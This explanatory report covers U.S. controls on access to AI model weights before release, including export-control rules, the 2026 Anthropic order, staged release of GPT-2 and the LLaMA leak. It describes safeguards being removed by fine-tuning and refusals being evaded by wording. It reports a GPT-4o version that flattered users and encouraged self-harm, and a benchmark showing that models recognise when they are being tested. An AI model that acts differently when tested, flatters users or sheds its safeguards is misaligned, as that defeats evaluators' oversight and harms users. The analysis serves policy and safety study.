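# Controls on access to AI model weights before public release, and the U.S. experience with them

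## What are model weights, and how can access to them be controlled?

Controls on access to AI model weights are laws, government orders and company practices that limit who may obtain or use a trained AI model before or at its public release. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's consent. The main U.S. legal tool has been export control. The Commerce Department issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, and that summer the government set up a voluntary review of unreleased models.

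### What the weights are

A large language model is a very long calculation. A program turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and arrives at a probability for each word or word-piece that might come next. The weights are the fixed numbers in those multiplications. They start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text, each time shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. The architecture specifies how many layers there are and which operations happen in which order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and architecture together make up the entire working model.

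The size of the file depends on the number of weights and how precisely the developer stores each one. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes. One with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying the smaller file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, and copying the larger takes about four and a half hours. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to a coarser value, can shrink the 140 gigabytes to about 35, with some loss of quality. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish their weight counts, so outsiders can only guess at the size of those files.

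Someone who has the weights file can run the model on chips with enough memory, without an internet connection and without paying the developer or having an account with it. The developer doesn't see the questions or answers, and any filters on its servers that block dangerous requests don't apply. The holder can also make exact copies of the file. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can add skills to the model or remove its habit of refusing certain requests, and it takes far less computing power than the original training. The holder can then share the modified model. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, users have downloaded the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing weights, are built on them.

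### Forms of release

Developers share their models to very different degrees, and each step outward costs them some of their power to take a model back.

Internal use is the most closed arrangement. Only the developer's own staff can run the model, and the weights are stored on machines that the company owns or rents. Renting involves another firm, such as Amazon, which Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* supplies computing power to Anthropic. The developer can still withdraw all access by closing employees' accounts, stopping the model or deleting the files, unless somebody has already copied the weights.

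A developer may then admit trusted partners, organisations chosen to use the model before the public can. For example, National Law Review reported that in July 2026 only approved U.S. institutions could use Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Staged release means starting with such a group and opening the model to everyone later. Partners usually get hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and never receive the weights. The developer can end a partner's access by closing its account, but it cannot recall answers the partner has saved.

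Public hosted access extends the same arrangement to anyone who signs up, either through an app or through an API, an interface by which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The developer keeps the weights, so people call the model closed-weight even when millions use it. The developer can also withdraw access quickly and completely. After the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 from every user in the world within hours, Rozenshtein writes. A developer can also act more narrowly, by barring one customer, switching off one function or adding safeguards to a model already in use. How narrowly it can act depends on what it knows about its users. Anthropic had to shut out everybody because it could not reliably sort them by nationality. As before, withdrawing access does not recover answers that users have saved,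 and a rival with enough of them can attempt distillation, which means training another model on the answers to give it similar abilities.

A developer that hands out a model's weights loses technical control over them and must rely on its legal rights. Some developers publish weights under a restricted licence, a contract that limits who may use them or for what. Under Meta's licences for its Llama models, for instance, companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for separate permission, and licensees must delete the weights if Meta ends the agreement over a breach. Meta can withdraw permission, go to court, and withhold later versions. But it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a user who ignores the licence, or whom Meta cannot identify, keeps a working model.

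A model whose weights anyone may download is usually called an open-weight model, whether or not a licence attaches conditions. A developer that releases weights this way also gives up most of its legal rights over them. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice with it, and it has no clause for revoking this permission. Z.ai could remove the weights from its own download page, but copies elsewhere would still work, and their holders could lawfully keep sharing them.

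### How U.S. export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use"), along with some military items. BIS's *Part 732* is the official guide to the order in which an exporter works through them. Suppose a company in California wants to send the weights of a new model to a customer in Brazil.

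The company first asks whether the weights are "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734* covers every item in the United States, every item of U.S. origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made items that contain controlled U.S. content or were made with specified U.S. technology. It excludes, among other things, published material, the results of fundamental research, and items that another agency alone controls, such as arms under the State Department's rules. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology. *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's export-control agency, defines technology as information, tangible or intangible, that is necessary for purposes such as the development, production or use of an item. A file of numbers can therefore qualify, and Rozenshtein regards weights as the part of an AI model that fits export control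 most cleanly. Even if the weights are subject to the EAR, the company does not necessarily need a licence.

Next, the company looks for the weights on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The company may classify its own product or ask BIS to do so, but a wrong classification does not excuse exporting without a required licence. For most entries, the company then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control. An X where Brazil meets the relevant reason means that the export needs a licence. Products that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that the list had an entry for the weights of advanced closed models, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 until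 BIS removed it effective November 19, 2026. BIS can also list an item temporarily, under a reserved series of numbers, while it decides on a lasting classification.

A product that is not on the list can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. These end-use and end-user rules apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. One of them, section 744.22, as worded in September 2022, required a licence for any item that the exporter knew was meant for a military-intelligence body of China, Russia or certain other countries. If the California company knows that its Brazilian customer will forward the weights to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, it needs a licence even if the model is not on the list. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and infers that awareness when a company consciously disregards known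 facts or wilfully avoids learning them.

Where a licence requirement exists, the company checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for a defined class of exports. Exceptions mostly apply to requirements that come from the list, and BIS generally does not allow them for end-use and end-user rules. If no exception applies, the company applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a policy stated in advance. Under a presumption of denial, the policy in section 744.22, BIS is expected to refuse unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. Case-by-case review has no such presumption. The choice of policy can matter as much as the licence requirement itself, and BIS can change the policy while leaving the requirement in place. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China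 and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Before refusing an application, BIS sends the applicant a letter with its reasons. The refusal takes effect 45 days later unless the applicant persuades BIS otherwise.

Under the rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a San Francisco AI company gives controlled weights to an Indian engineer who is in its office on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to India. "Release" includes spoken or written exchange, as well as letting the person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology. Conversely, BIS does not count it as an export to send or store unclassified technology or software abroad under strong end-to-end encryption, provided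 that no third party gets the means of decryption and the sender does not intentionally store the file in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. An AI company could keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland on those terms.

BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. "Foreign national" means the same thing in the EAR. A Canadian researcher working at an American AI company on a visa is a foreign person until she receives a green card. Foreign persons also include foreign governments and companies organised under foreign law.

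Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough, except for some encryption software and for files that direct a machine to make firearm parts. Weights that an AI company puts on an open download page under the MIT licence are therefore excluded, but the same file remains subject to the EAR if the company sends it only to ten customers who promise not to share it. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers weights that anyone can download but only under a restrictive licence. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* concluded that it would cover many open-weight models, depending on the terms of their licences.

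The requirements described so far apply to every exporter, but BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for particular exports, without public rulemaking. Section 744.22, for example, provides for such notices where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in the countries concerned. In each letter, BIS states which items or activities need a licence, how it will review applications and how to apply (BIS, 2024). A recipient that goes ahead without a licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach of the EAR. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order was an is-informed letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

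### Copies, use and outputs

A rule about access to a model can apply to copies of the weights, use of the running model, or particular outputs. Rozenshtein separates the three in his analysis of the Anthropic order because they affect different people.

A control on copies requires the developer to get permission before sending the weights file abroad or giving it to a foreign person within the country. When a model is available only through hosted access, ordinary customers are not affected, since the weights never leave the servers. The people affected are the developer's employees who work with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

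A control on use governs sending requests to the model and getting answers back. It can cut off every foreign customer while the weights file stays where it is. To comply, the developer has to know who its users are. Whether such use counts as an export under the EAR is disputed.

A control on outputs covers only certain content, such as information that would help someone build a tool for cyberattacks, and leaves most use unrestricted. The legal basis would be the definition of technology. An answer containing information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item is arguably technology itself, whether or not the model that produced it is controlled. Compliance then depends on how well the developer's filters recognise such answers. A developer can enforce limits on use or outputs only while it runs the model itself or through a cloud company under contract. Once others hold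 the weights, they can decide what to ask the model and who else may use it.

Suppose a programmer in Toronto, who is a Canadian citizen, asks a model on a server in Virginia to repair an online shop's billing page. A control on copies of the weights does not affect her, because the weights stay on the server. A ban on foreign use prevents her from using the model at all. A control on outputs allows the repair, and the developer has to refuse only if she then asks for working code to break into a hospital's network.

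## Why restrict access before release rather than after?

Software makers often fix faults after release by sending out a patch. The case for controlling AI models earlier rests on four claims: developers cannot recall weights once they have published them; anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them; some dangerous abilities come to light only after release; and defenders need time to repair computer systems before attackers have the same tool. Critics have answered these claims and also question an assumption behind all four, that withholding a model keeps its abilities from attackers.

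### A release that nobody can undo

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) bases his argument on the distinction between an AI model as information and as a working tool. Publishing the weights gives people the information, while hosted access only lets them use the tool within limits the host sets. Shevlane saw two weaknesses in sharing information, which are that the giver cannot take it back and that recipients can pass it on. Both matter because it is hard to forecast what people will do with a new technology.

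Withholding part of the information does not solve the problem. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final code needed to generate text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them a working chatbot. Shevlane concluded that no partial disclosure gives people enough knowledge to use a model for good but not enough to misuse it.

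Another compromise is to let only approved people download the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six degrees of release, from fully closed to fully open, and judged restricted downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because the developer cannot see whether recipients share the file. Meta intended LLaMA for selected researchers, but its weights leaked in 2023. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

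*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which later had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better one but could not have made anyone switch to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, removing a file from download sites is a real obstacle for casual misusers but not for determined ones.

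*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional". The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, which itself publishes weights. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, so waiting preserves both choices. This is a reason to delay release even when a model is probably safe. But this reason alone would justify waiting forever, so other considerations have to determine the length of the delay.

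### Safeguards in other people's hands

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a model that behaves safely in a closed setting may not do so after its weights are published, because anyone who holds the weights can remove its filters and train away its refusals. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers, but they expected that some later ones would be too risky to publish, at least at first.

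Safeguards designed to survive retraining have not yet solved this problem. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers keep undoing them, and that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo even a much tougher one. (Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better for some subjects.) A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to test what the model can do after someone deliberately alters it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer, OpenAI, had reported such a test before release. The altered versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

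Hosted models can also be misused, since users find wordings that get past the refusals, but the developer can still respond. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which confines the danger mostly to well-resourced groups. However, one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who could not have removed them themselves.

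The same freedom to alter a model also makes open weights valuable, and delaying their release postpones the benefits. Casper and colleagues say the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them, and that built-in safety measures prevent some legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people abuse each other online. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending records to another company. Developers can adapt it to languages that large firms neglect, and security teams can use it on their own machines to look for flaws.

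Defenders of restriction reply that some of these benefits do not require publication. Shevlane suggested that academics could run tests on a private model's inner workings without receiving the weights. Seger and colleagues favoured interfaces that let vetted researchers retrain a model on the developer's servers, although they conceded that developers may limit what the researchers can see and change. Another reply is to delay only a few models. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight policy, recommends a tiered approach, with open release where it is safe and deferral where it is not. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models whose risky abilities approach or match the frontier. The value of openness is thus a strong objection to restricting open models in general, but a weaker one to holding back a handful of them for a few weeks. Even then, the delay mainly burdens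 researchers and small organisations that have not been vetted.

### Abilities that surface late

A developer does not know everything its model can do when training ends. Some abilities appear only when users phrase a task cleverly or connect the model to other software, and Seger and colleagues note that people sometimes discover new ones many months after release. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. In late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used the model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use, but Anthropic learned of both while it still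 held the weights and could decide who else should have the model.

This claim weakens the case it is meant to support, because if dangerous abilities take months to emerge, a few weeks of testing before release will miss many of them. Tests may also become less informative as models improve, because models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this by asking twelve models to judge whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Its main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models were also well above chance. On some sets of test questions, three of the leading models gave an average probability above 83% that they were looking at a test. A model that recognises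 a test may not behave differently in it, but a developer cannot rule this out from good results alone.

Seger and colleagues also warned that developers who choose their own auditors can pick friendly ones who are less likely to find something embarrassing. They proposed that governments consider making audits compulsory for large and potentially dangerous models.

Staged release partly makes up for the weakness of tests, because people use the model while the developer can still change course. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms in between. Seger and colleagues proposed a version in which the developer hosts the model at every stage. They reasoned that if the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is good evidence that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, because anyone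 holding the weights could remove those safeguards. The method is slow, however. Solaiman observed that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### A head start for defenders

An attacker who has found a flaw in a program needs only a way to exploit it, while the defender has to write a repair, test that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) represents this difference as a game in which an AI company first decides when each side gets a new model, and the defender and attacker then compete. Giving both sides the same model helps the attacker more, because the model speeds up only some of the defender's steps. In 80–95% of the simulated cases, the company's best move was to give the model to defenders first. The simulation's inputs came from structured questioning of language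 models, so those percentages deserve little weight, but the reasoning about repair times does not depend on them.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large U.S. organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, a head start with Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source code for flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the public record of software flaws at these firms with that at Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and took no longer than before to fix them. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Part of that fall simply reflects the rise in disclosures, since the number of flaws exploited stayed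 about the same. Still, the extra disclosures did not produce the extra attacks that had been a serious worry.

Mosk's comparison has limits. Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, and the data show when a company issued a fix but not when its customers installed it. The study also cannot show what would have happened if everyone had received the model in April. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet disclosed, which suggests how much work must fit into a head start.

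Developers of open-weight models have begun to copy the practice. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also listed 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in the article knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

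Two weeks may not be enough. A head start works only if the chosen defenders finish before public release and before attackers get an equivalent model by another route, a condition that Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states mathematically. Let defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, with both times random, and let the window last τ years. The chance of success is then

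μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95, which means an average wait of just over a year. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4), a two-week window succeeds about 14% of the time and a three-month window about 57%. Even an unlimited window succeeds only 81% of the time, because attackers sometimes find their substitute first. These inputs are all assumptions, but the results show why a short delay helps only defenders who can act fast.

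Somebody also has to choose who gets a head start. In Mosk's data the losers include independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws and earn a reward for each valid report. Those who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, which may have benefited other companies' software. Firms in excluded countries had no such compensation from Anthropic. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a model available only to a closed circle leaves defence narrow and dependent on one vendor's private decisions. Governments are also tempted to make such decisions privately. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objected that the U.S. process had given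 about 100 organisations early access without published criteria. Those with access are not secure either, since a supplier or its government can revoke it after a country's cyber defence has come to depend on it, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that controlled access gives developers too much power. He answered that outside bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them. De Mooy wants published eligibility criteria, written reasons, a right of appeal and automatic release when the review period ends. Another remedy is to admit many more people. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks identities instead of picking a few partners, and the company has described expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Wider access spreads the benefit but creates more chances for a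 leak or an impostor. Favouritism is thus a flaw in how a delay is run, and open rules can reduce it, but any head start will still exclude some people.

### Does withholding a model keep its abilities from attackers?

Kapoor and colleagues agree that a developer cannot undo an open release. What they dispute is how much this matters when the same harm is already possible by other means. They ask for the *marginal risk* of an open model, meaning the misuse it adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already allow. Their method has six steps:

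1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. When they applied the list themselves, they reached opposite conclusions about different harms. They found that open image models had added considerably to the production of fake sexual pictures of real people, since anyone could adapt the models to a particular victim and run them on a phone. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this,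 and attackers already had other automated tools.

The second finding dates from February 2024 and has held up poorly. Axios reported that, by August 2026, Chinese open-weight models were closing in on the leading U.S. models' ability to find and exploit flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had said their answer assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Giving defenders a head start is an attempt to keep that assumption true. The framework can therefore support or oppose a delay, depending on what the comparison shows.

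A more basic reply is that the baseline moves. If a model may be released whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, developers can reach a very dangerous one in small steps. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% over the one before raise it by about 63% in total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the boiling frog and says that companies or regulators must first set a level of risk they will tolerate, then measure each release against that as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports, for example, that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Other open-weight models of the time did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so its release added little risk by the marginal test, even though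 people could now download a model that nearly matched the frontier on that measure.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not cover unforeseen dangers or provide a rule for weighing risks against benefits. Commey supplies part of such a rule by asking whom restrictions delay. State agencies and organised criminals may be able to steal weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital's security team probably cannot. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and ordinary defenders have a 50% chance. Without release, 50% of the defenders and 39% of the attackers would therefore still lack a substitute after a year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it immediately would give defenders the larger expected gain in ability at that point.

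That result favours release only if the calculation leaves out a third group: casual wrongdoers who have no other source of the ability and so gain almost all of it from publication. Once they are included, the answer depends on how much damage they do, how much good the defenders do and how harmful an irreversible mistake would be. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and each was best under some assumptions. Using his model to choose between them would require measurements that hardly anyone has made, most importantly of how long each group would take to find a substitute.

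### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden hazard that would do 50 units of harm to society a month. A month of testing before release would find 80% of such hazards, and the developer would fix the hazard or withhold the model. The month's delay loses 10 units of benefits.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights and any harm lasts 24 months because nobody can recall them. The expected harm is 5% × 50 × 24, or 60 units. Testing prevents 80% of it, which saves 48 units and costs 10. Now suppose the developer only hosts the model and can withdraw it within a month of the harm beginning. The expected harm is then 5% × 50 × 1, or 2.5 units. Testing saves 2 units but still costs 10, a net loss of 8.

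The first result changes if another company will publish an equivalent model with the same hazard *m* months after the planned release. The harm would begin at that point anyway, so holding back the first model prevents only *m* months of it. Testing saves 5% × 50 × 80% × *m*, or 2*m* units, and the delay loses 10, so testing is worthwhile only when *m* exceeds 5. With a lead of three months, it saves only 6 units. The break-even lead is the loss from the delay divided by the harm that testing prevents per month.

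Weaker tests raise the break-even lead. It doubles to 10 months if models recognise the tests and the developer finds only 40% of hazards, though testing would still be well worth the delay if no rival published for 24 months. If the chance of a hazard is 1% instead of 5%, the break-even lead is 25 months, which is longer than the harm would last, so the delay is never worthwhile.

Staged release lowers the break-even lead. Suppose the developer offers hosted access at once and withholds only the weights for a month. Suppose also that this delay loses only 4 units, because most customers can already use the model, and that a month of real use exposes 80% of hazards. Any harm in that first month happens with or without the delay, so the delay saves 2(*m* − 1) units. It is worthwhile when *m* exceeds 3.

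*m* depends on the next developer willing to publish weights, not on how many closed models are just as good. If a company's model only equals one that anybody can already download, its *m* is zero and the marginal-risk objection applies in full. *m* also depends on what companies expect of each other. If two companies are a month apart and each assumes that the other will publish without testing, each will conclude that delaying its own release to test isn't worthwhile. A rule that makes both of them test removes that reason to skip testing, provided that no third company outside the rule is about to publish an equivalent model.

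## What did the United States try before 2025?

American AI companies experimented with restricted release several years before the federal government acted on model weights. OpenAI spent most of 2019 releasing one language model in stages, and in 2023 Meta tried to share another with researchers only. The first federal action, in late 2023, was a reporting requirement that did not limit release.

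### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, but the company published only the smallest version, which had 124 million. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as the uses the company feared. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one. The company knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped fewer would do so at first while the field discussed what to publish. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

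The plan for a staged release came only in May, when OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights. It judged this version much less open to misuse than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar. OpenAI released a version with 774 million weights in August and the full model in November.

Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) summarises the agreement OpenAI used for sharing the model. Partners could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially. They had to report on their work every four weeks and submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

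The partners' findings were mixed. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives average scores of 6.07 for the version published in May, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the version anyone could already download, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. The company also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

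Misuse of GPT-2 might have been rare because the delayed release worked or because the model was never very dangerous, and OpenAI had no comparison that could separate the two explanations. Solaiman and colleagues also thought staging the release mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skills, and conceded that they could not easily monitor states or sophisticated criminals.

OpenAI's lead over other developers lasted less than nine months. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show it could be done. Other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field one complete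 example of a staged release. Before its first announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or when other laboratories would publish such systems, so it could not have calculated how much time a delay would gain.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* announced four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights on February 24, 2023. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models. Academics, industry laboratories and people at government or civil-society organisations could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research use.

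A week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other. According to the AI researcher Shawn Presser, the leaker accidentally included in the torrent the download link Meta had sent him as an approved applicant, and the link worked for anyone. Presser said he shared the link and Meta shut it off within two hours. By then he had his own copy, and 90 minutes after starting work he had put the files on a commercial storage service for others to download.

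Meta screened people once, before giving them the files, and relied on their promises after that. Presser thought the company could probably identify the leaker from its list of links. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 1,000 recipients has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With four recipients it is 0.4%. Solaiman and colleagues had warned of this trade-off between access and security in 2019, and OpenAI had given some of its partners only an interface for generating text from the larger models.

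Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also sent copyright complaints to sites hosting the files, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*).

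On June 6, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a U.S. Senate subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak, had apparently not meaningfully assessed the risk, and had done little to stop the model from answering dangerous requests. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whether it had considered hosted access instead, and whether it had a policy on which models should stay private. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science.

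The senators had no law to enforce. The leak had shown that weak access controls might fail within days, and Meta responded by largely dropping them rather than strengthening them. In July 2023, it released Llama 2 for research and commercial use under a licence that most companies could accept.

### A duty to report

That same month, seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect unreleased weights from theft. President Biden turned part of this into an obligation on October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register. The order told the Commerce Department to demand continuing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models, with at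 least tens of billions of weights, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company had to report three kinds of information:

- its training activities and how it protected them;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and computer security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By that estimate, the training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations,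 roughly half of one percent of the general threshold, so the order would not have required Meta to report the model that had alarmed the senators.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. The act also allows the government to require information from companies, including for studies of what an industry can produce. Critics objected that Congress had meant the act to secure supplies, not to supervise the safety of software. BIS, which carried out the duty for the Commerce Department, answered that military equipment and cybersecurity products increasingly depend on AI, so the government needed to know which models were available, how reliable they were, whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them, and what dangers the defence industry should prepare for.

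Even on that reading, BIS could not use the reporting power to stop a release. A company could report that it held the only copy of its weights, describe its physical and digital security, and still publish the weights the next day.

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, including who held the weights and how they were protected, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have to confirm for seven more quarters after its last reportable activity that it had nothing to add. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

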